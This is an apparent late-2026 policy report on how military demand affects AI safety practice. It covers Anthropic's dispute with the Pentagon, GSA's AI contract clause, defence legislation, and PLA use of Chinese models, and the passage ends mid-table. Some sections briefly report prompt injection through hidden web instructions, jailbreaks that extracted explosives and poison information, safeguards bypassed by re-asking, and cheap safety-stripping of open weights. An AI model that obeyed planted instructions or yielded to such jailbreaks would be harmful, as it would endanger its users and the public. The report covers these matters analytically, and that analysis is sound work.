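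Courts rarely grant requests for a rehearing by the full court, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks one is likely here because the full court has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. There was no public sign of a decision by early December. The government also appealed Lin's March injunction, but that appeal was on hold while the Washington case continued.

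The Pentagon began replacing Claude before the judges ruled. Michael told reporters that it had moved about 90% of its classified AI work off Claude by 10 September and that he expected to finish that month. Maven had switched months earlier. The replacements come from OpenAI, Google and xAI. Michael said Maven's users liked the newer ChatGPT models much better than Claude (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*), though he had an interest in praising the replacements. One anonymous official said that Claude at home did in 20 minutes what took four hours on government systems, but much of that difference came from limits on the Pentagon's software.

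Michael also admitted that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute with Anthropic, so some of the move to several suppliers would probably have happened anyway.

Some government agencies kept working with Anthropic. In April, during the phase-out, the NSA and NASA reportedly began deploying Mythos, an Anthropic model that is good at finding security flaws. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, so at least one Pentagon agency seems to have wanted Anthropic's technology while Pentagon leaders were calling the company a threat.

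### What the contract was worth

Anthropic's 2025 agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million over two years. By the end of October 2026, Anthropic's sales were running at $81 billion a year (Rai, *Anthropic IPO*), or about $222 million a day, which is more than the whole contract was worth. When the company went public in November, investors bought 1.127 billion shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026). They paid about $93.5 billion in total, more than 460 times the contract's maximum value.

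The ceiling leaves out some defence revenue, because agencies also reached Claude through Palantir and other contractors. Even so, the Pentagon's spending gave the department little power over a company of Anthropic's size. Hegseth's order barring military contractors from any commercial activity with Anthropic was a much greater danger. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all work for the military, so the ban would have cut Anthropic off from some of the most important companies in its industry.

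Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars". More than 100 business customers had contacted it with concerns. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competitor's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. By September, Anthropic was saying it had already lost billions in business, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

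The forecast given to Lin assumed that the full measures would stay in place, but she suspended them on 26 March, within a month of Hegseth's announcement. The D.C. Circuit then left only the narrower Pentagon ban in place. Anthropic's revenue still grew 47% from the second quarter to the third, reaching $16.96 billion. It might have grown faster without the dispute, so these figures do not disprove the claim of lost business.

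Investors also seem to have been reassured. Google and Microsoft, both Pentagon suppliers, were among the companies that took part in a separate $26 billion sale of Anthropic shares in November, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). Hegseth's original order would have barred them from doing so.

Anthropic could therefore afford to refuse the clause, but many companies could not. A start-up that earned half its revenue from defence might have accepted it immediately. Without the injunction, Anthropic might not have been able to afford to refuse either, because its customers were worried about their own government contracts.

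### Whether ordinary customers got weaker safeguards

By early December there was no public evidence that any company had weakened the safeguards on its ordinary products because of a Pentagon contract. The documented changes concern government versions of the products and the terms for government customers.

The clearest case is Anthropic, which loosened its usage policy for the military and gave Claude Gov a monitoring system that could not intervene. The commercial version kept filters that can detect harmful activity as it happens and sometimes stop it. When the commercial model refused the CDC's requests, Anthropic arranged for the agency to use Claude in a way that suited its work. Lin's account of the incident mentions no change for other customers.

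Anthropic's promise to pause development lapsed on 24 February, the day Hegseth delivered his ultimatum. The ultimatum cannot have caused this, because a new safety policy takes longer than a day to write. Hegseth was also demanding changes to the usage policy, not to the rules on pausing. Months of Pentagon pressure might still have contributed.

OpenAI says it refused to improve performance on national security work by removing technical safeguards. It held back GPT-6.1 Astra on safety grounds in September while it had a Pentagon contract, so the contract did not prevent that decision. The models on GenAI.mil are versions adapted for government, which is consistent with companies keeping military changes out of their public products.

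xAI's Grok shows that a defence contract need not improve civilian safeguards either. Hegseth announced in January that Grok would join the Pentagon's networks, when it was already notorious for its willingness to create sexually explicit images of children. The Pentagon did not cause that failure, and it did not make a repair the price of admission.

Outsiders would struggle to detect some kinds of change. Usage policies are public, but a company can adjust safety training without telling anyone, and a model that refuses slightly less often may just seem better tuned. Companies also reduce refusals because customers dislike needless ones, so such a change would not by itself be evidence of Pentagon influence.

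The D.C. Circuit's ruling makes it more likely that defence contracts will change the safeguards on commercial models. If trained refusals can count as manipulation, a supplier has a reason to remove them from any model it sells to the Pentagon. Anthropic and OpenAI can afford a separate government version, but a smaller developer might find it cheaper to train one model with fewer refusals and sell it to all its customers.

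## Whether military terms spread into civilian rules in the United States

Anthropic could refuse the Pentagon's terms because it had many other customers. Refusing would become harder if the rest of the federal government adopted the same terms. In March 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that agencies across the government can use, proposed very similar terms.

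### The March draft

The draft clause, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out on 6 March, three days after Hegseth signed the designation of Anthropic. It would have licensed the government to use a vendor's AI system "for any lawful Government purpose" for the length of the contract. It would also have barred the system from refusing requests because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", and overridden any conflicting commercial terms.

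The law firm Baker Botts (2026) read the terms as targeting the filters, standing instructions and restrictions on use around a model. If a vendor's filter blocked questions about dangerous pathogens, for example, the vendor would probably have had to lift it for a health official with a lawful reason to ask. Vendors would not have had to retrain a model or alter its weights (its trained parameters), so a company could have left its safety training alone.

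The Pentagon is the most likely source of these two terms. Hegseth's January strategy had ordered the same language into military contracts, and GSA had just removed Anthropic from its own contract programmes, as the law firm Venable recounts in *GSA Proposes New Contract Clause Focused on the Government Use of AI* (2026). The draft cites civilian policy documents for several other provisions but gives no source for the licence or the ban on refusals. It is dated February 2026, so GSA had probably written much of it before Hegseth signed the designation. That makes it look more like a copy of existing Pentagon policy than a reaction to the final break with Anthropic. GSA may also have had its own reasons, since no agency wants a supplier's policy to interrupt its work.

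Three other terms caused problems, and two of them clearly came from civilian policy. The draft banned foreign AI, including any component made or controlled by a foreign company. It cited an April 2025 memo from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, although that memo only told agencies to maximise use of American products. The draft also required vendors to make "commercial efforts" to follow "unbiased AI principles", which Trump had introduced in a July 2025 order against "woke" AI. Models had to be truthful and politically neutral, and the draft named diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of a dogma that models must not favour.

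The remaining term required vendors to disclose whether they had modified their systems to comply with any rules other than those of the US federal government. A company that had adjusted a model to comply with European law would have had to report this within 30 days of winning a contract. Read literally, the wording also covered US state laws.

### Why contractors objected

Many of the companies the draft would have affected do not make AI models. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. Such a firm may get its model through a standard online agreement it cannot negotiate, but the draft would have made it responsible for the developer's compliance with the whole clause. If its assurances proved wrong, it might have faced triple damages under the False Claims Act, the main federal law against defrauding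 the government.

Some of the terms also worked against each other. Developers make models decline certain questions because the answers would be unreliable, so removing those refusals could violate the clause's requirement for truthful answers. The ban on foreign components was hard to apply to an American model that relied on Kenyan data labellers, Taiwanese chip factories and open-source code from several countries. Venable also pointed to a legal obstacle, which is that contracting officers buying commercial products need a waiver before adding terms inconsistent with normal commercial practice.

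Baker Botts warned that AI companies with little federal revenue might leave the GSA market, which would force agencies to buy from weaker suppliers. The Pentagon had taken a similar risk and still found eight companies willing to sign. But GSA's demands applied to far more firms, and many could not promise to meet them because they did not control the model. That probably gave their objections more weight than Anthropic's had at the Pentagon.

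### What GSA dropped and what it kept

GSA published a revised draft on 17 June and issued the final clause on 28 September. The clause took effect on 19 October as a "class deviation", which lets GSA use it immediately, though GSA still plans to put it through formal rulemaking. The table draws on Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026) for the June draft and mainly on Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) for the final clause.

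| Term | March draft | June draft | Final clause | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government's licence | Any lawful government purpose | Only the purposes and work in the contract or order | Apparently as in June | Dropped |
| Refusals based on vendor policy | Forbidden | No ban | Apparently as in June | Dropped |
| Foreign AI | Forbidden, including components | Vendors must maximise use of American-controlled models | As in June, with exceptions for some open models | Diluted |
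| Changes made to satisfy outside rules | Disclose | Disclose | Disclose if made for a foreign government | Mostly kept |
| "Unbiased AI" principles | Commercial efforts to comply | Must comply | Reasonable efforts to be accurate | Diluted |

The two proposed terms that most resembled the Pentagon's were therefore dropped after about three months, without taking effect. PSC (2026), a trade association for government contractors, welcomed the narrower licence. Mondaq's account of the later changes does not mention that the lawful-purpose wording or the ban on refusals returned.

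Vendors can apparently keep their filters and usage policies as long as these do not conflict with the clause, which still overrides commercial terms. An agency could bring back much of the March licence by writing a very broad purpose into an individual order. But a vendor that objected would then only have to refuse that order, rather than a condition on every sale.

In June GSA made the neutrality rules stricter by removing the words "commercial efforts", so vendors would have had to ensure compliance. The final clause is looser and requires only "reasonable efforts" to "design, train, and configure" a model to be accurate and objective and to indicate uncertainty. *'Hallelujah'* (Will, 2026) takes its title from the response to the change by Jessica Tillipman, a procurement scholar who had found the earlier requirement unworkable.

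The government can still test models for "unsolicited ideological content". Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, told Will that she did not know exactly what that meant. The government could also suspend a model at any time, according to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Because this part of the clause concerns training, it could affect how a company's main model discusses politics with ordinary customers. The final wording makes that less likely, since it mostly calls for the accuracy that paying customers want anyway.

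The disclosure duty now covers changes that a company makes at a foreign government's request or to meet foreign requirements, according to MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect*. It does not forbid those changes, so a company can follow European safety law and still sell to the US government. But the duty could discourage a vendor from making them if it expects officials to hold the disclosure against it.

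GSA also made an exception for "fully open" models, whose developers publish the training code and data as well as the weights. Contractors need not pass the rules on foreign control down to suppliers of these models. The exception does not cover open-weight models, whose developers publish only the weights. These include most well-known open models from China and the United States.

A defence rule probably did influence another part of the final clause, on ordinary computer security. Vendors must report certain security incidents within 72 hours and preserve the evidence for 90 days. Crowell & Moring's *AI for Government* (2026) notes that this resembles the Pentagon's standing contract clause on cyber incidents, which has the same two periods, and the government's programme for approving cloud services. Many laws have a 72-hour deadline, but the match on both periods makes borrowing more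 likely. The requirement was in the March draft and stayed in through both revisions, perhaps because defence contractors already knew how to follow it.

The final clause could also make civilian safeguards easier to monitor. A contractor must tell the government within seven days about a material change that weakens a model's guardrails, so agencies using a developer's main model under the clause should learn if the developer weakens its safety training. The public might not find out, because the notice goes to a contracting officer.

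### The defence bill

The annual defence authorisation bill, which sets Pentagon policy, could put limits on military AI into law, but Congress had not passed the fiscal 2027 version by early December. MeriTalk reported that the House approved its text on 22 July by 219 votes to 206, eight days after a Senate vote to begin debate failed. The Senate rules on autonomous weapons are therefore still a committee proposal.

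The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft on 10 June. It kept the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" from Directive 3000.09 and tried to explain what the phrase means for a machine, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). If a drone selects its own targets, an operator would have to be able to supervise it, stop it and take manual control. The drone would have to send the operator enough data to do this, and record the data and logic behind its choice of target. None of these features requires a person to approve each attack, so the main gap in the directive would remain.

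The committee would also write the directive's review process into law and have the Pentagon's operational testing office check that systems work in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts. That office has already lost staff, and the Pentagon's budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Unless Congress restores the money, the office would have to do more testing with fewer people.

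The committee would forbid the use of AI or autonomy for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation" of a nuclear weapon. This would put into law a ban similar to one in Biden's framework that Trump's Memorandum 11 does not repeat. It would not stop the military from using AI to choose nuclear targets, a use that Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed to ban in a separate bill.

Both chambers want better records of failures. The Senate committee's repository would cover failures, near misses and unintended behaviour. The House programme would go further in one respect by requiring the Pentagon to fix the faults it found as well as track them.

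These duties fall on the Pentagon, but contracts would extend several of them to suppliers, because a weapon cannot keep a record or respond to a stop command unless its builder designed it to. Recording the "logic" of a choice would be difficult for a company that supplies a language model, because a model's stated reasons may not be the ones that produced its answer. GSA dealt with a similar problem by asking vendors to summarise the steps a system records without explaining its internal reasoning, and the Senate committee may have to make the same distinction.

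Other provisions would affect suppliers more directly. In its comparison of the two bills, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) lists Section 1637, which would change defence contract rules to stop vendors from training commercial models on government data. Baker Botts also mentions forthcoming security requirements under the fiscal 2026 defence law that would cover source code, model weights and training methods. If a company has to protect its weights against theft to meet Pentagon requirements, other customers who rely on the same weights benefit too.

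The Senate rules come largely from a bill by two senior Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons. The Republican majority accepted the rules into its own draft, which gives them a better chance of becoming law than a partisan amendment would have. The committee was less specific about domestic surveillance than other Democratic senators had been, so Congress has made less progress on Anthropic's surveillance limit than on its other limit. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomy, so the committee was setting conditions for military AI while encouraging its use.

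### China and the dispute over state laws

Security rivalry can also affect civilian law without anyone copying a military rule. Supporters of a federal law to stop states from regulating AI argue that following fifty different sets of state rules will slow American developers in their competition with China. OpenAI and Google made versions of this argument in 2025.

Congress twice declined to override state AI laws in 2025. In July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and in December negotiators left a similar measure out of the fiscal 2026 defence bill. Supporters may have chosen the defence bill because they saw state AI laws as a security problem, but that bill also passes almost every year, which makes it attractive for measures that would fail alone.

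Later that month Trump signed an order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and described the United States as being in a race with adversaries. But an order is weaker than a statute. Baker Botts doubts that executive orders can show what Congress intended, which a court would need to know before finding that a state law obstructs federal policy. The firm also reported that 36 state attorneys general had organised a coalition against federal override.

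New York's RAISE Act shows that the argument had changed little by late 2026. The law, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027. On 17 November 2026 the state's attorney general, Letitia James, announced a new unit to lead its enforcement, according to a notice beside Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026). She would have had little reason to create the unit if Congress had overridden the law. Nobody yet knows how strictly the unit will enforce the law.

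Competition with China is a weak reason to strike down this law. Publishing a plan and reporting incidents takes staff time but need not delay a model by months, and large developers already publish safety frameworks. Competition is a better argument for a single national standard, which could spare companies the cost of complying with fifty versions without reducing protection, though companies would want that standard even without a Chinese rival.

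Federal contracts offered another way to weaken state laws. Baker Botts pointed out that GSA could make vendors choose between federal sales and state requirements without winning a court case against a state. Its example was a Colorado law that required companies to avoid algorithmic discrimination. If a vendor tested its model for racial bias to comply with that law, GSA might have treated the result as forbidden ideology. GSA reduced that risk by removing the reference to diversity in June and most of the neutrality rules in September. It also narrowed the disclosure duty, so vendors no longer have to worry that they must report complying with a state law.

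### Civilian rules in military policy

Some terms that the Pentagon and GSA now share began on the civilian side. Trump's order on "woke" AI came about six months before Hegseth's ban on models with ideological "tuning", so the Pentagon was following White House policy for the whole government. In an April 2025 memo, OMB told agencies to stop vendors from training models on government data without permission. GSA put that rule into its clause, and section 1637 would add a similar one to defence contracts.

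Memorandum 11 could extend this pattern, because it calls for the new policy on AI in national security systems to match civilian guidance where appropriate. Civilian agencies must assess the impact of high-impact AI, and the March draft of the GSA clause required vendors to supply the documents for those assessments. If defence agencies required the same assessment, vendors could give civilian and defence agencies the same evidence. But "where appropriate" lets officials leave out any civilian guidance they think unsuitable for military work.

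## Whether military use changes safety practice at Chinese AI companies

Researchers have no Chinese equivalent of the Anthropic lawsuit, so they rely mainly on notices in which PLA units invite companies to bid for work. These notices show that the PLA wants the same models that businesses and programmers use, but give much less evidence of whether its interest has changed how developers make those models safe.

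### What PLA units ask companies for

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for proposals that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024 in *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026). They used keyword searches and a language model to pick these requests out of a larger collection, then had a language model translate them. They read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals. The study focuses on command, intelligence, cyber operations and targeting, and leaves most robots and vehicles for later work.

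The figure of 9,000 is less significant than it seems, because "AI-related" includes data management, virtual reality and factory equipment as well as language models. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Most budgets were fairly small and deadlines were often three to six months, which suggests that units were experimenting.

Some of the experiments were ambitious. One unit wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once at distances of over 200 miles. Other units asked for software that could find submarines in sonar data, predict social unrest from news and social media, or swap faces in videos.

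Some notices also name particular models. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, an April 2026 article by McFaul and Bresnick, reports requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek. In August 2025 one unit wanted a DeepSeek model for translation, document writing and flight path analysis. Another notice was for using DeepSeek to help command a group of uncrewed vehicles. A PLA laboratory wanted sixteen Nvidia chips for infrared and electromagnetic research with DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen.

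The clearest example in cyber operations is a March 2025 request from a unit in Anhui Province for a cyber range, a practice network where people rehearse attacks and defence. The range had to work with "DeepSeek and other large models" and offer "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

A request is good evidence that a unit wanted something and expected that a company could supply it, but it does not prove that anyone won the contract, delivered the system or made it work. A request that names DeepSeek also does not show that DeepSeek offered to help, because a software contractor could build the system around a copy of its model.

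The wording can also mislead, because the Chinese term for "target" may mean any object that software detects, as Probasco and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the space requests. Their collection leaves out classified documents, which presumably cover the most sensitive work. The study is also hard to check because the notices are no longer online and the authors withheld the references, though they invite questions about their sources. It therefore remains unclear how much the PLA relies on commercial models, although its interest in them is well established.

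### The accusations against Zhipu and Alibaba

The most detailed allegations about a developer's own ties to the military concern Zhipu, also known as Z.ai. The US government restricted its access to American technology in 2025, alleging that it had helped the Chinese military with AI research. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China published a joint report on Chinese models, with an annex on Zhipu and the PLA Cyberspace Force. World Journal's *CNN獨家：黑名單中企智譜 疑用Nvidia晶片練AI*, a Chinese-language news report, says the investigation found that people connected with Chinese military hacking units had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times.

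Repeated visits are better evidence of a relationship than a request that names a public model, because someone at Zhipu presumably received the visitors. But the visitors could have come to buy a product, discuss research or recruit staff, so the visits do not establish that Zhipu changed a model for them. The committees were also making a political case for American alternatives to Chinese AI, and put some of their material in a classified annex that outsiders cannot assess.

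Another allegation concerns civilian intelligence. Between 2018 and 2021, four of Zhipu's founders worked on a research project that received money from an institute with "very strong ties" to China's Ministry of State Security, according to Britain's MI5. The Straits Times' *Z.ai founders worked on research funded by China institute* reports that the project included a database of "China-related key persons". It is unclear what the founders knew about the institute. The project ended well before Zhipu built its current models, so it is weak evidence about how the company makes them safe.

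Zhipu has said that the American decision to restrict its access to technology "lacked factual basis". When reporters asked about the founders' project, Liu Chang of the Chinese embassy in Washington said he was not familiar with the specifics and that China opposed attempts to "throw mud" at it. Beijing has responded in more detail to a separate American charge, that Chinese companies improperly trained their models on the answers of American ones. National Law Review's *China's Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of "Industrial-Scale" AI Distillation* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry denied the charge in September and called the technique normal throughout the industry. The ministry addressed commercial copying but not the PLA's use of the models.

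Alibaba is challenging in court the Pentagon's June 2026 decision to add it and Baidu to a list of companies that allegedly aid China's military. Alibaba denies any military ties and says it builds its products for retail, logistics and business technology. In October a federal judge protected its use of lobbyists who also work for Pentagon contractors but left it on the list while its main challenge continues, according to The Straits Times' *Alibaba wins injunction against Pentagon contract restrictions tied to China blacklist*.

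Alibaba's denial is consistent with the PLA laboratory's plan to use Qwen, because Alibaba publishes many Qwen models and the laboratory could download one without dealing with the company.

### How open-weight models reach the army

Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the select committee, raised the same problem in a January letter about DeepSeek. He said that the PLA used DeepSeek's model, but that there was no public indication the company was a military contractor when the American chipmaker Nvidia gave it technical help. He concluded that military-civil fusion makes commercial and military organisations impossible to tell apart, according to MeriTalk's *House China Chair Warns Nvidia Chips Are Powering China's Military AI*. A simpler explanation is that the model's weights are open, and PLA units used it in the same way as thousands of other organisations.

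DeepSeek might see a unit or its contractor download the weights, but it would not see the questions or answers. The table compares this route with two others.

| How the PLA gets the model | Whether the developer would know | Safeguards the developer still controls |
|---|---|---|
| Buys a system from the developer | Yes | Whatever the contract leaves in place |
| Uses the developer's online service through a contractor | Perhaps, from account records | Usage policy, filters and monitoring |
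| Downloads published weights and runs them on a closed network | Probably not | None, although safety training stays in the model until someone removes it |

A Chinese developer's licence could forbid military use of downloaded weights, but the developer would have to discover a violation and then enforce the licence against the People's Liberation Army, which belongs to the ruling Communist Party. Few developers would want to start such a dispute, and none could count on winning it.

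The safety training is also a weak obstacle. The House Homeland Security Committee says that anyone can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's newest open model with a few thousand dollars of computing. The PLA can easily afford that, so it has little reason to ask Zhipu for a public model with fewer refusals. The Pentagon, by contrast, had to bargain with Anthropic because Anthropic does not publish Claude's weights. Open release therefore makes it less likely that PLA demands will weaken the safeguards in the public version.

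Military use is also less likely to improve civilian safety when the PLA downloads a model, because a unit that finds a fault can repair its own copy without telling anyone.

Other users have the same freedom. World Journal reports that the FBI has listed Zhipu's model among several that a hacking tool called Artex can use. American officials suspect that hackers used Artex to enter an unclassified network shared by the CIA and other intelligence agencies. This does not show that Zhipu took part in the break-in or knew about it. Similarly, finding a Chinese model in a PLA system does not show that its developer helped the PLA or knew that it was using the model.

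Some Chinese models are closed, however. Alibaba kept Qwen-3.7 closed, then announced in July 2026 that Qwen-3.8 would be open, according to *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter from the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI). If the PLA wanted a closed model, it would normally need the developer's help, which would put the developer in a position much more like Anthropic's.

### What tests of Chinese models have found

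Chinese developers have made formal safety promises. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, Zhipu joined leading Western companies in promising to publish a safety framework and set limits on the risks it would accept. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, made commitments on safety teams and testing through a Chinese industry alliance. Outsiders can judge the companies against these promises, but tests of the models are better evidence of what the companies do.

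DeepSeek's models perform poorly on safety. ASPI reports that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that users could get past DeepSeek's cybersecurity safeguards by asking again. AI agents built on DeepSeek's models are 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions, according to a June report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. An attacker might, for example, hide such an instruction in a web page that the agent reads. CNAS gives this as a relative figure, so a business cannot tell from it alone how often its own agent would fail.

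Zhipu's newest model raises a more serious problem, because the company published the weights of a system with advanced hacking capabilities. In September an American developer reported that the model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu and has an interest in making its model sound dangerous, but NIST also called the model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far, according to the House Homeland Security Committee.

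The two companies therefore released models with similar abilities in very different ways. Anthropic restricted its model to selected organisations, which let it watch for misuse and withdraw access. Zhipu released its model's weights and cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded. The difference between the companies matters more in the decision to release than in the other four parts of safety practice.

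Chinese models' political controls are harder to remove than their safeguards against dangerous information. The China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, found that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the official political guidance. Yet Lingua Sinica's *The Risks and Rewards of Chinese AI* reports that several of the models gave information about explosives and poisons when testers used jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around safeguards. CNAS (2026) examined systems from Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Tencent and Zhipu, and found that their alignment with Communist Party ideology deepens with every new model.

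If military ties weakened safeguards, DeepSeek should look safer than Zhipu, because public evidence links DeepSeek's models to the PLA but does not show that the company worked for the PLA. Published test results do not show DeepSeek to be safer. The comparison is rough because evaluators tested different models for different dangers, and DeepSeek could have undisclosed military contracts.

A better comparison would run the same tests on models of the same age and group their developers by whether they had worked for the PLA. However, researchers would struggle to confirm which developers had no military exposure. US blacklists are a poor guide because a listing reflects the US government's view of a company, which the company may dispute, and the absence of a listing may only mean that officials have not investigated.

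### The PLA's own worries about control

The PLA has its own reasons to want AI that commanders can control. For *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the army's official newspaper, the *People's Liberation Army Daily*. He used keyword combinations to find articles stating that a human commander keeps the final decision, or responsibility for it, when forces use AI.

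The number of such articles rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI also grew, from 967 articles to 2,513, so the frequency of the reassurance rose from about one article for every 21 on AI to one for every 16. Keyword counts don't measure how strongly an article makes the point or what officers privately think. But the newspaper belongs to the Central Military Commission, the PLA's highest command body, so the repeated message is good evidence of official policy.

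The newspaper's main argument is that only a human commander can bear the risks and responsibilities of war. This is mostly a point about accountability, so better software would not resolve it. Even if a system never misidentified a ship, it would still be unclear who should be held responsible for sinking one.

Lim thinks the PLA is losing the people this policy depends on. In January 2026 the Defence Ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two top PLA leaders with substantial operational experience. Five of the six officers Xi appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 are gone. Probasco and colleagues say the PLA sees AI decision aids as a way to make up for weaknesses in its officer corps. But an officer who needs the software because he lacks experience may not know when to overrule it.

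The three Georgetown researchers gave a similar warning in *Foreign Affairs* that the PLA may be tempted to let decision systems stand in for experienced officers. They also identified a reliability problem. According to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*, the PLA has little recent combat experience and lacks much of the data it needs to train military AI, such as classified pictures of equipment and the signatures of different radars. A commercial model that performs well in an office has probably not learned from such data either.

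There is only weak evidence that these worries have become technical requirements for suppliers. PLA units can write detailed specifications. One request for software to detect fake videos specified four detection models and three sets of test data. One request for a command system called for communications with "low response latency, and high reliability", and another called for software that could take feedback from people or AI agents while it ran. The feedback might help an operator correct the system, but neither request clearly guarantees the final human decision that the newspaper promises.

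A rule that no weapon may fire until an officer confirms the target, or a limit on the rate of false identifications, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, the effect on companies such as DeepSeek might be small, because a contractor could put the confirmation step in the software around the model without changing the model.

### Regulation, competition and military demand

Civilian regulation best explains the models' political controls. Companies that offer chatbots to the Chinese public must test for forbidden political content whether or not they have a military customer, while China largely lacks binding tests for dangerous capabilities. Companies that concentrate on the tests they have to pass would likely produce models like these, with firm political guidance and weak protection against hacking.

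China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, also called in September for tighter government supervision of AI and more Party control over it. He wanted this to protect political stability, defend against cyberattacks and compete militarily with countries such as the United States, according to Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros* (2026). Chen treated competition with the United States as a reason to supervise AI more closely, whereas Trump used the same rivalry to justify refusing common AI rules. Security rivalry could therefore make Chinese rules stricter even if the PLA never asks a developer for anything, although such rules might mainly protect the Party.

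Commercial competition better explains why Chinese companies publish powerful models cheaply. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, describes how wide use brings improvements from outside developers, which attract more users. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face hosted more than 100,000 models derived from Qwen. An unnamed source at a Chinese company that foreign AI specialists visited in May hoped the attention would bring in customers such as Apple and Walmart, according to Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs*. DeepSeek's founder has said he decided to hire language-model researchers only after ChatGPT became popular.

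Civilian business also involves far more money than the PLA requests the Georgetown researchers studied. Most of those requests had small budgets, whereas RAND put private AI investment by Chinese technology companies, such as Alibaba and ByteDance, at tens of billions of dollars. A developer would be unwise to weaken a model it sells worldwide for a six-month military experiment. Secret contracts could be much larger, but they would have to be very large to outweigh the civilian market.

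This competition is partly state policy. China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state support helps developers survive heavy losses, according to the House Homeland Security Committee. During the July conference at which Xi endorsed "open source and openness", Alibaba announced that Qwen-3.8 would be open. The timing is consistent with both political encouragement and a commercial decision, neither of which would require a military purpose.

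Military demand could still have a marginal effect. The Decoder reports that the government offers subsidies and tax incentives to civilian firms that adapt their products for the PLA. A small company might change its whole product to get them. Many PLA requests also require domestic technology, according to McFaul and Bresnick. But Beijing is also pressing civilian developers to use Chinese chips, so a company that switches to Huawei hardware may be responding to the PLA's requirements, the government's pressure, or both.

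There is no clear public case of a Chinese developer changing its safeguards because of military work. The most useful records, such as the terms of completed contracts, developers' internal safety tests and the PLA's own evaluations, are not public. A Chinese developer could already be supplying the PLA with a separate model that refuses fewer requests, as American companies supply government versions of theirs, and tests of its public model would not detect this.

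## How controls on chips, models and research affect safety work

The PLA can run a commercial model without its developer's help, so the United States tries to limit the computing power available to Chinese AI companies in general through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces. BIS describes its 2022 and 2023 rules as restricting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage", but companies use the same chips to train ordinary chatbots.

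### How the chip controls work

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it can perform each second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second and has a TPP of 15,832. American controls already required a licence to send advanced AI chips to about 40 countries, or to a company anywhere whose ultimate parent is Chinese, according to Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026).

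The Trump administration loosened the controls on some chips in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 and similar chips to China case by case. According to Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026), the chips had to have a total processing performance below 21,000 and pass independent tests in the United States. Those tests covered the chips' performance and security, not the safety of models that buyers would train on them.

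Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that by May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 chips for Chinese buyers, including 150,000 for Tencent, but that none had shipped. Nvidia has since stopped H200 shipments to China.

### Renting computing power abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import the best chips could rent time on them in another country, apparently without breaking American rules. A US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule that took effect on 19 November requires a licence to supply chips to a foreign data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance, a measure of computing power). The rule also covers customers from Macau and countries under an American arms embargo. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) estimates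 that 758 H100s would exceed the limit.

Suppose a Beijing start-up wants to rent H100s that a Malaysian company has already installed. The table applies the new threshold.

| What the Malaysian company rents out | Total TPP | Over the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| 700 H100s to the start-up | 11.1 million | No |
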